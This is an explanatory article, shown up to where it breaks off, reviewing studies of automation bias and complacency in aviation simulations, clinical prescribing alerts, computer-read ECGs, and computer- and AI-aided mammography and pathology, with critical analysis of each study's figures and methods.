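If people miss events because they have stopped looking, the next question is when they stop. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people spend four 30-minute sessions at a computer flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed.

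For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high reliability every 10 minutes. Participants with the changing routine caught 82 percent of its failures, while those with the constant one caught 33 percent. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly every failure with either kind of routine, so the failures weren't hard to see.

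The constant condition included a routine that performed consistently poorly, so people relaxing around a very good system can't fully explain the lapse. Steady performance may itself have encouraged a habitual way of dividing attention, which the changes every 10 minutes disrupted.

The 33 percent figure doesn't by itself prove complacency, because even a sensible person who also had to manage steering and fuel would sometimes look away from the automated task and miss some failures. To show that participants looked too rarely, researchers would have to calculate how often participants should have looked. But the variable-reliability group had the same tasks and caught more than twice the share of failures, so competing work doesn't account for all the misses.

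In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman ran a follow-up in which the automation failed only once in a session, which is closer to how good equipment behaves. Among participants doing several tasks at once, more noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10.

### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias largely by attention. In their model, people are inclined to some degree to leave the checking to the machine, depending on their attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the system has been. When other tasks compete for attention, people with this inclination look at the underlying readings less often, or look without processing them properly.

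When a person doesn't check the machine and it turns out to be right, nothing goes wrong, and the habit of not checking grows stronger. If the machine was wrong, the person misses a problem or follows bad advice, and becomes more watchful after discovering the error.

This explains why the lapses in the 1993 experiment appeared only when people had other tasks, and why they took time to develop. It also explains commission errors by people who looked at the gauge, provided they looked inattentively. The scenario studies are consistent with it too, since they made sure participants had taken in both sources.

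The corrective half of the model works only if people find out about their errors. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge that nobody responded to returned to normal after 10 seconds. Anyone looking elsewhere could miss the event, never learn that it had happened, and be as reassured as if the aid had worked. This may help explain how people can keep relying on a system that fails fairly often.

The model is easier to apply after an experiment than to test. Researchers can attribute a high detection rate to recent experience of failures, and a low one to workload or a strong initial readiness to rely on the machine. Unless they measure attention separately from errors, for example by recording which readings people open before they decide, they can fit the model to almost any result.

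### The disputed 70 percent threshold

An aid can be so unreliable that people do better without it. The usual estimate of this threshold is about 70 percent reliability, from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of experiments with imperfect diagnostic aids. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put it at around 75 percent and add that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

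They also express the threshold as a d′ (pronounced "d-prime") of 1.35. This is a measure of how well a person or an aid distinguishes real events from non-events:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. An aid that catches 75 percent of real events and raises a false alarm on 25 percent of non-events has a d′ of 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35.

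Someone who used the aid perfectly would have no such threshold, because even weak evidence helps when weighted correctly. When a person and an aid make independent errors, the best possible combined d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. Suppose a person alone is right 75 percent of the time, and the person and the aid are each as accurate on events as on non-events. With perfect weighting, a 60 percent reliable aid would raise the person's accuracy only to 76 percent. An 85 percent reliable aid would raise it to 89 percent, and a 96 percent reliable aid to 97 percent.

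Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60, 85 and 96 percent reliable. The 85 and 96 percent aids improved people's ability to distinguish signals from non-signals, and the 60 percent aid did not. These results are compatible with a threshold between 60 and 85 percent but don't establish one. Even perfect use of the 60 percent aid would produce only a small gain, so the lack of improvement doesn't show that the aid did harm. Bartlett and McCarley also note that in recent studies, people with an aid fell well short of the best performance possible with it.

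A single threshold is also unlikely to hold for every task, because it must depend partly on how well people do alone. Skitka's unaided participants scored 83.68 out of 100. Someone who always obeyed an aid that was right on 80 events would score only 80, even though the aid would be well above the supposed threshold. On a task where people alone are right only 55 percent of the time, obeying a 65 percent reliable aid would help. People don't always obey, and Wickens and Colcombe point out that how much people depend on an aid can change with how obvious its errors are. The 70 percent threshold is best read as a rough average over the tasks researchers happened to study.

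### Laboratory failures and real aircraft

Skitka's students had two five-minute practice runs before the experiment and received course credit for taking part. Professional pilots have far more training and far more to lose from a mistake, yet almost all of Mosier's pilots followed the false fire message. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Inexperience alone therefore doesn't explain the students' errors, although their error rate can't be assumed to hold for pilots.

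The failure rates are a bigger obstacle. In Skitka's experiment the aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes of flying, about once every five and a half minutes. No airline would keep such a system in service. The frequent failures also give participants many chances to learn that the aid is unreliable. If the attention model is right, people would miss or follow a larger share of failures when they are rare.

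They could still make fewer errors in total. With the aid, Skitka's students made a little over six omission and commission errors per 100 events. If an aid failed on one event in 1,000, someone who never checked it would make one such error per 1,000 events. How acceptable that rate is depends on the consequences of an error. Pressing the wrong button in Skitka's simulation had no consequences for the participant, but shutting down the wrong engine on a twin-engine plane can leave it without enough power to reach an airport.

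## What did studies of clinical decision support find?

Clinical decision support usually improves decisions overall, but it also causes clinicians to make some errors they would not have made without it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) systematically reviewed studies of automation bias in medicine, aviation and other fields. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes the review in detail and adds an experiment with family doctors.

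### The 2012 review

The search found 13,821 papers, of which 74 met the criteria. About two fifths of these came from health care and a third from aviation. Only four were good enough and similar enough to pool. Each compared health workers who had wrong computer output with others who did the same task without it. With the wrong output, 231 of 427 decisions were wrong (54 percent), compared with 172 of 407 (42 percent) without it. Wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

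Three of the four studies behind this figure tested computer-read electrocardiograms, and together they carry 87 percent of the weight. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten orders for infusions, which is not quite the same as taking advice. The analysis also seems to have counted each participant in one electrocardiogram study twice, once for reading the trace and once for choosing a treatment. That study has only a tenth of the weight, so correcting the double count would change the figure very little.

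Goddard considers negative consultations, in which users change a right answer to a wrong one, the clearest measure of automation bias. Four studies reported them, at rates from 6 to 11 percent of cases. The studies didn't report how often the advice was right, so the rates can't be ranked. The 11 percent comes from a study of doctors who looked up answers in electronic sources they chose themselves, which is more like searching a library than receiving a recommendation.

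The review also collected factors that might raise or lower the bias, though the evidence for many comes from only one or two studies. People new to a task tended to follow wrong advice more often, but they also gained most from the support. Low confidence in one's own answer, high trust in the system, heavy workload and time pressure were generally associated with more reliance on the system. In one study, people were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. In other studies, people relied on the system more appropriately when it showed its reasoning or gave an updated confidence level with each piece of advice. Results for training and accountability were mixed.

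### Prescribing

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 Australian medical students nine fictitious patients, each with a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe. One order on each list was unsafe for that patient. For three patients, the prescribing system had no alerts. For another three, it flagged the unsafe order, and for the last three, it missed the unsafe order and flagged a safe one. The researchers warned students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and told them to trust the system's standard drug reference if it conflicted with the alerts.

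| Support | Missed the unsafe order | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong alerts | 78% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented misses in 41 percent of scenarios, and wrong ones added misses in 29 percent. If students always behaved this way, a system would reduce missed errors overall as long as it caught more than about 41 percent of unsafe orders. That calculation leaves out the harm from false alarms, which made students in this experiment withhold medicines that patients needed.

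The 78 percent may be too high for a system that misses an error without also giving a false alarm. Every scenario with wrong alerts contained both a missed error and a false alarm, and a student who saw the false alarm may have assumed the system had found the problem and stopped looking.

Neither longer lists nor an interruption in which students had to calculate a dose before continuing made a significant difference to either kind of error. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the unsafe order in 79 percent of the simple scenarios and 75 percent of the complex ones. Without alerts, they missed it about equally often in both, so the complex scenarios may not have been much harder. After an interruption, the half-finished orders were still on the screen, so students could see where they had stopped.

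The system also logged when students opened the drug reference. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera analyzed these logs in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019). In scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent 34 percent of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 27 percent with wrong alerts and 18 percent with correct ones. Those who didn't open the entry for the flagged medicine were more likely to act on a false alarm.

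Among students who opened the right drug reference entry, 46 percent still missed the unsafe order when the alerts were wrong. But 35 percent missed it when there were no alerts, so much of this was ordinary difficulty in reading a drug reference and applying it to a patient. About 46 percent also followed a false alarm after opening the entry that contradicted it. Unlike Skitka's simulation, this experiment shows that some people opened the evidence and still made the error, although we can't tell from the logs whether they took it in.

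Goddard's own experiment used written advice instead of alerts. Twenty-six British general practitioners (GPs) each worked through 20 cases online. For each case, they typed a prescription, saw advice from a simulated system and could then change their answer. The advice was right in 364 of the 520 cases, or 70 percent. The share of right prescriptions rose from 50 to 58 percent after the GPs saw the advice. The GPs changed 68 prescriptions from wrong to right (13.1 percent of all cases) and 27 from right to wrong (5.2 percent).

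Goddard presents the 27 switches from a right to a wrong prescription as the main evidence of overreliance, but the GPs made more errors by rejecting good advice. A GP who followed every recommendation would have been right 70 percent of the time. After the advice, 190 prescriptions that had been wrong at first were still wrong. Only 156 pieces of advice were wrong, and 27 of those went to GPs whose first answer was right. Wrong advice could therefore account for at most 129 of the 190, so in at least 61 cases the GP had seen right advice and not taken it.

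The GPs also seem to have been poor at telling good advice from bad. Of the 95 changes that turned a wrong prescription right or a right one wrong, 28 percent were for the worse, close to the 30 percent of advice that was wrong. The GPs were less confident in the answers they went on to change, but confidence may be a poor guide to when to defer. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) reports that confidence correlated poorly with accuracy among doctors reading electrocardiograms.

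Goddard recruited most of these participants by emailing about 3,000 GPs, so they may not be typical. The scoring may also have inflated the number of changes in both directions. When a GP gave no dose at first, Goddard counted that answer as right if the GP then copied a wrong dose, and as wrong if the GP then added the right one.

### Computer-read electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) machine records the heart's electrical activity and usually supplies a computer interpretation with the trace. These interpretations are wrong often enough that researchers studying automation bias hardly need to plant errors. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared automatic readings for 526 patients with a careful analysis of the traces and found that about 39 percent of the readings were incorrect.

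In a study by Tsai, one of those Goddard pooled, 30 physicians read ECGs with or without the computer's interpretation. When the computer's interpretation was wrong, physicians who saw it agreed with it in 93 of 180 readings, or 52 percent. Physicians who hadn't seen it made the same mistake in 78 of 180, or 43 percent. Doctors also tend to misread the traces that the software misreads, so the computer's interpretation accounted for only about 8 of the 52 percentage points.

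*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) tested 105 hospital residents, doctors still in specialist training, whom the pooled analysis seems to have counted twice. The residents heard a short case and received the same ECG, but some copies included a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischemia, a lack of blood supply to the heart. The false reading did not significantly affect how residents interpreted the ECG. However, 30 percent of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10 percent of the others.

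The gap remained among residents who had themselves misread the trace as ischemia. Of those shown the false reading, 54 percent recommended the procedure, compared with 25 percent of those not shown it. Perhaps seeing the same diagnosis from the computer made them confident enough to act on their mistake. If so, studies that record only the diagnosis will miss part of the harm. The trial used a single ECG, though, so the size of the effect could be specific to that case.

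Similar errors affect real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* followed up 988 Swedish primary-care patients whom software had diagnosed with one of these rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was false in 89. Doctors left 36 of the 89 uncorrected, and 12 patients took unnecessary anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, cite an earlier study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, with unnecessary treatment in 10 percent of cases. Neither result includes a comparison with clinicians working without the software, and given Tsai's experiment, it would be wrong to blame the software for every uncorrected diagnosis.

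Doctors often overrule the software. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 automatic reports from one Los Angeles hospital with the versions physicians signed, and found that physicians had changed 31 percent of them. The rate fell from 42 percent in 2011–12 to 18 percent in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the software improved, which is likely, but the rate would also fall if physicians had grown more deferential to it. Someone would have to reread a sample of the unchanged reports to separate the two explanations.

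They also found that physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 25 percent of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42 percent, and those with more than 36 years changed 28 percent. Deference therefore didn't simply decline with experience, although Goddard found that GPs with longer careers changed fewer answers on the system's advice. A change could be anything from a new diagnosis to a reworded phrase.

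### Diagnostic software

Before chatbots, the closest thing to a general medical adviser was a program that took a patient's symptoms and test results and returned a ranked list of possible diseases. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) tested two of these programs: ILIAD, which covered 920 diseases, and Quick Medical Reference, which covered 623. They recruited 216 people, divided equally among senior physicians, residents and final-year medical students. For each of nine difficult cases drawn from real patients, participants listed likely diagnoses before and after using the software.

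The right diagnosis was on the list in 39.5 percent of cases before the consultation and 45.4 percent after it, and students gained the most. Participants added the right diagnosis in 232 cases (12.0 percent) and dropped it in 117 (6.0 percent). They found it in about 20 percent of the cases where they had lacked it, and lost it in about 15 percent of the cases where they had already listed it.

Some of the 117 losses may not be due to automation bias. Every participant used the software, so there was no comparison group that reconsidered the cases without it, and people may drop a correct diagnosis when they rethink a hard case on their own. Some of the 232 gains may also have come from rethinking the case rather than from the software. Clinicians may restore a dropped diagnosis to the list of possibilities when the next test result arrives, whereas a wrong prescription goes to the patient.

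### Alert fatigue

Prescribing systems can also cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many warnings that they stop paying attention and override most of them, including some that matter. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera note that overriding is common in practice.

A department, or even one doctor on the same morning, can show both alert fatigue and automation bias, although they look like opposites. Goddard's review cites a distinction between compliance, which is responding when a system signals a problem, and reliance, which is doing nothing when it signals that all is well. Constant false alarms give a doctor good reason to ignore alerts, but they don't suggest that the system misses problems. A system that warns about every trivial drug interaction may even seem unlikely to miss a serious one.

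Suppose a department writes 1,000 drug orders. The system raises 100 alerts, 10 of them for unsafe orders, and misses another 5 unsafe orders. If doctors override nine in ten alerts without reading them, about 9 of the 10 flagged unsafe orders go through. If they also assume that an order without an alert is safe, the 5 missed orders go through as well. The override rate doesn't count those missed orders, and it overstates the problem of ignored alerts, because 90 of the 100 alerts were for safe orders and should be overridden.

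Lyell's students saw very few alerts and had little time to grow tired of them. Doctors on a busy ward would probably obey fewer than 64 percent of false alarms. Their omission errors might not fall in the same way, because alert fatigue gives them no extra reason to check orders the system didn't flag. Even the students overrode correct alerts in 8 percent of scenarios, and so made the error the alert described. A common reason was that the patient already took the medicine.

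*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a systematic review by Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), suggests that designing alerts better and tailoring them to each clinician's role may reduce alert fatigue. Hospitals can also switch off the least useful warnings, which should make clinicians take the remaining ones more seriously. But if clinicians assume that no warning means it is safe to proceed, they may be less likely to catch the occasional real danger that a deleted warning would have flagged.

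### Does the bias need competing tasks?

Cockpit researchers generally thought that people rely too much on automation only when they are doing several tasks at once, as in the 1993 monitoring experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* likewise lists multitasking among the conditions in which people using decision support catch the fewest errors, along with using a usually reliable system and working at the end of a shift.

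*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias in single tasks as well. These tasks were mostly diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice took a lot of work to check. Few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, but Lyell's prescribing experiment did. The students in that experiment had no time limit and had a second task only in the interrupted scenarios.

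Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. A person with nothing to do but watch a gauge will see the needle move, and will miss it only when another task competes for their attention. Checking a drug alert takes more work, because a doctor has to open a reference, find the relevant warning and compare it with the patient's history. Doctors may skip this work even when they aren't busy, and those who do it can still make mistakes.

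However, students did not make more errors on the longer prescribing lists, as would be expected if the work of checking causes the bias. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that even the short lists may have been complex enough to produce the full effect. Testing this would require a version of the task in which students could check an alert at a glance.

The evidence on mental effort also fits poorly with the idea that overload causes the bias. In a separate analysis of the same experiment, students who missed unsafe orders had a lower cognitive load than those who caught them, probably because they were checking less and so had less to think about. Lyell and Coiera's review proposes reducing cognitive load as a remedy. That may help clinicians who want to check but can't keep up, but those who already find the task easy because they leave it to the alerts would still have no obvious reason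 to check.

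## What did computer aids do to the reading of mammograms and other medical images?

A radiologist can check a computer's mark on a mammogram by looking again at one spot, but checking for anything the computer failed to mark means searching the whole image again. Omission errors are therefore harder for a radiologist to catch than commission errors.

### The read-first rule

Older CAD software marked features such as calcium deposits and masses on digitized mammograms for the radiologist. R2's ImageChecker marked about 90 percent of cancers in one evaluation, but it also averaged two marks per case. Few women who go for screening have cancer, so almost all the marks were false alarms.

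Radiologists were supposed to search the whole image as usual before looking at the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD). A radiologist who does this and keeps every suspicious finding from the first search can only add findings after seeing the marks, so CAD could cause unnecessary tests but not missed cancers. The safeguard fails if the radiologist searches less carefully because the marks are still to come, or drops a finding because the software did not mark it.

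### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what readers do when CAD misses a cancer. In an earlier British trial, 50 readers had assessed 180 cases with and without the CAD tool ImageChecker, which had no significant effect on their accuracy. But CAD had missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. Of the 30 cancer cases, CAD had marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9.

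Twenty readers from the earlier trial went through the new set with CAD and decided which women to recall for more tests. The researchers told them to look at the films first, but didn't tell them that CAD had missed two thirds of the cancers. They recalled only 52 percent of the women with cancer. To find out whether the cases were just hard, the researchers then gave the same films to 19 other readers, who worked without CAD. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each group.

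| Cases | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 30 women without cancer | about 93% | about 88% |

Some of these unmarked cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, and Alberdi and colleagues set aside six as undetectable after six senior readers had reviewed them. Readers with CAD recalled 33 percent of the rest, compared with 54 percent for readers without it.

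The missing marks may not account for the whole gap. Readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, as they would if they were more reluctant to recall anyone. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. Suppose a general reluctance lowered recall of the correctly marked cancers from 90 to 81 percent. On the normal curve used for d′, the same shift would lower recall of the unmarked cancers from 46 to about 31 percent. Only about 10 of the 25 points would then be due to the missing marks, although having CAD may have caused some of the reluctance.

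Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers either stopped searching too early or saw something suspicious and reinterpreted it as harmless because CAD had not marked it. Reading the images before seeing CAD's marks protects against stopping early but not against reinterpretation. In the earlier trial, readers using CAD tended to move toward the correct decision, no recall, for healthy women they had been unsure about without it. The missing marks seem to have reassured them, which offers some support for reinterpretation.

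It was also reasonable, given their experience. Each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial had only one or two cancers without marks, alongside 6 to 11 healthy women without marks. The new set had 9 unmarked cancers and 18 healthy women without marks. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful.

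### CAD in everyday practice

US regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998, and the first large study of its use there found mainly an increase in false alarms. Joshua Fenton's team examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that 32 percent more women were recalled with CAD and 20 percent more had a biopsy, with no clear improvement in finding cancer. The researchers estimated that for every additional cancer found because of CAD, 156 women were recalled unnecessarily and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy.

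NEJM Clinician reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent at the facilities that adopted CAD. That is about 30 more false recalls per 1,000 healthy women. If the software placed two marks on each case, as ImageChecker did, those 1,000 women would have had about 2,000 false marks. Radiologists could therefore have dismissed more than 98 percent of the false marks and still produced this increase. A tool with so many false alarms can do considerable harm even when its users are skeptical of it.

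Only seven facilities adopted CAD, and other changes there could have affected the results. A later, larger study, Lehman, Wellman and Buist's *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), used more than 625,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) reports that CAD improved no measure of accuracy, overall or in subgroups of women. Neither study assigned CAD at random. Both looked at older software, so their results may not hold for current AI.

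### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for breast findings, and the category helps determine what happens to the patient next. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

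| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. They had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a finding look more serious than it was.

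The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists compares readings with correct suggestions to readings with wrong ones, so it does not show how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. If they would have been right 60 percent of the time on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others.

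Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the study can't show how large the effect would be in routine screening because it used a simulated system with a high error rate. A real system may fail mostly on subtle cancers that radiologists also find difficult, or it may make mistakes that they would spot at once. The errors the researchers chose might not resemble either kind. The readings also had no consequences for patients.

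Overall accuracy depends strongly on how often the suggestions are wrong. In the last 40 cases, 30 percent were wrong, and at that level the inexperienced radiologists' two rates give an overall accuracy of about 62 percent. If only 2 percent were wrong and the two rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 78 percent. But the rates might change, since radiologists who rarely saw a mistake could become more trusting.

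Unlike Dratsch's experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI had falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without AI but only 23 percent with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60 to 47 percent, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63 percent. These results suggest that false AI findings mislead inexperienced readers most, though each figure is based on only 30 readings.

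People may follow wrong advice from colleagues as readily as wrong advice from a computer. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a human, with about twice the odds of reaching the right decision. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8 percent, against 85.0 percent when a human did), because the AI raised more false alarms.

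### Where readers look when the AI misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system. The researchers chose many cases on which the AI failed. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something in 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

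On the 14 missed cancers, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, which means a typical reader caught 5 or 6 of the cancers instead of about 10. Readers also fixed their gaze on particular areas slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane takes the eye-tracking data as the explanation, writing that "the visual search itself contracted". But the difference was less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. That seems unlikely to explain so many missed cancers by itself, although an average could hide a larger change at the spot where the cancer was. Readers may more often have looked at the suspicious area and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

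Surprisingly, readers made fewer false recalls when they saw the AI's false marks. For the 14 healthy women in whom the AI had marked something, readers correctly decided against recall 39 percent of the time with AI and 21 percent without it. The system marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion and displayed the score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, and two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them, so this result doesn't show that readers would resist a false mark with a score of 90.

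Another possibility is that readers simply recalled fewer women in the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. Alberdi's readers with CAD showed a similar pattern. Every reader used AI in the second round, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the order. Having half the readers start with AI would have helped.

Marks can also direct attention usefully. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes another eye-tracking study, in which AI improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them focus more on suspicious areas.

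### Counting tumor cells against the clock

Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, often have to estimate a number rather than decide whether something is there. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task while seeing estimates from a working AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

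The AI reduced the mean error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. By this standard, the experts followed the AI from a wrong answer to a right one in 29 of 560 readings, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 38. These 38 negative consultations are 7 percent of the readings, within the 6 to 11 percent range that Goddard's review found.

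An estimate can become more accurate and still end up on the wrong side of the cutoff. If the true figure is 26 percent, changing an estimate from 40 to 24 percent reduces the error from 14 points to 2 but turns a right answer into a wrong one. As in Friedman and colleagues' study of diagnostic software, no group repeated the task unaided, so the AI may not have caused all 38 errors.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency for a number that someone has seen to pull their own estimate toward it. They modeled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

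Final estimate ≈ 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate (plus a constant)

The weight on the AI was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Giving the AI about half the weight isn't necessarily a mistake, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates is usually sensible. The model may also overestimate the AI's influence, because the expert and the AI judge the same image, and a second unaided estimate would tend to resemble the AI's even if the expert never saw the AI's estimate.

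The experts did distinguish between good and bad advice. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Time pressure did not make negative consultations more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could be due to chance.

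### How large errors and overall benefit fit together

The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Lund University says the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for them.

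| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from Sánchez, who also reports that AI reduced the work of reading by 44 percent. The other results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. A cancer that the AI missed and radiologists then overlooked could later appear as an interval cancer. The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent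 lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial rules out a large increase but does not establish a reduction.

These results could occur even if readers do much worse on the cancers that an AI misses. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and the AI marks the cancer in 900 of them. If readers' sensitivity on the other 100 falls from 71 to 39 percent, as in Taib's experiment, they miss 32 cancers they would otherwise have caught. If the marks raise their sensitivity on the 900 by just 5 percentage points, they find 45 more, so the program still finds 13 more cancers overall.

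The balance depends on how often the AI fails. If it missed 350 of the 1,000 cancers, the share in Taib's test set, the same changes would lose 112 detections and gain about 33. An experiment with many planted failures can therefore show serious harm from a tool that would help in practice. Conversely, a good overall result doesn't mean that readers catch the tool's mistakes.

MASAI can't show how much radiologists deferred to the AI, because it tested a whole screening process. Some of the benefit may have come from the AI's marks, and some from sending riskier mammograms to two readers. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram, whereas the CAD and AI experiments mostly compared individual readers with and without an aid.

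Finding more cancers also does not necessarily save more lives. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

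Results from colonoscopy are similarly mixed. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8 percent of patients with computer-aided detection and 40.4 percent without it. But in a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, the detection rate in colonoscopies they performed without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after their centers introduced it. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so differences between the patients could explain the fall. If the doctors did become less skilled or less watchful, a trial that measured only their performance with the aid would not show it.

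## What happens when a generative assistant is wrong?

Good chatbots make few mistakes on the short questions that suit experiments, so researchers studying how people react to these mistakes usually have to cause them. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, across three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Each trial was one person's attempt at one puzzle.

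### A chatbot with hidden instructions

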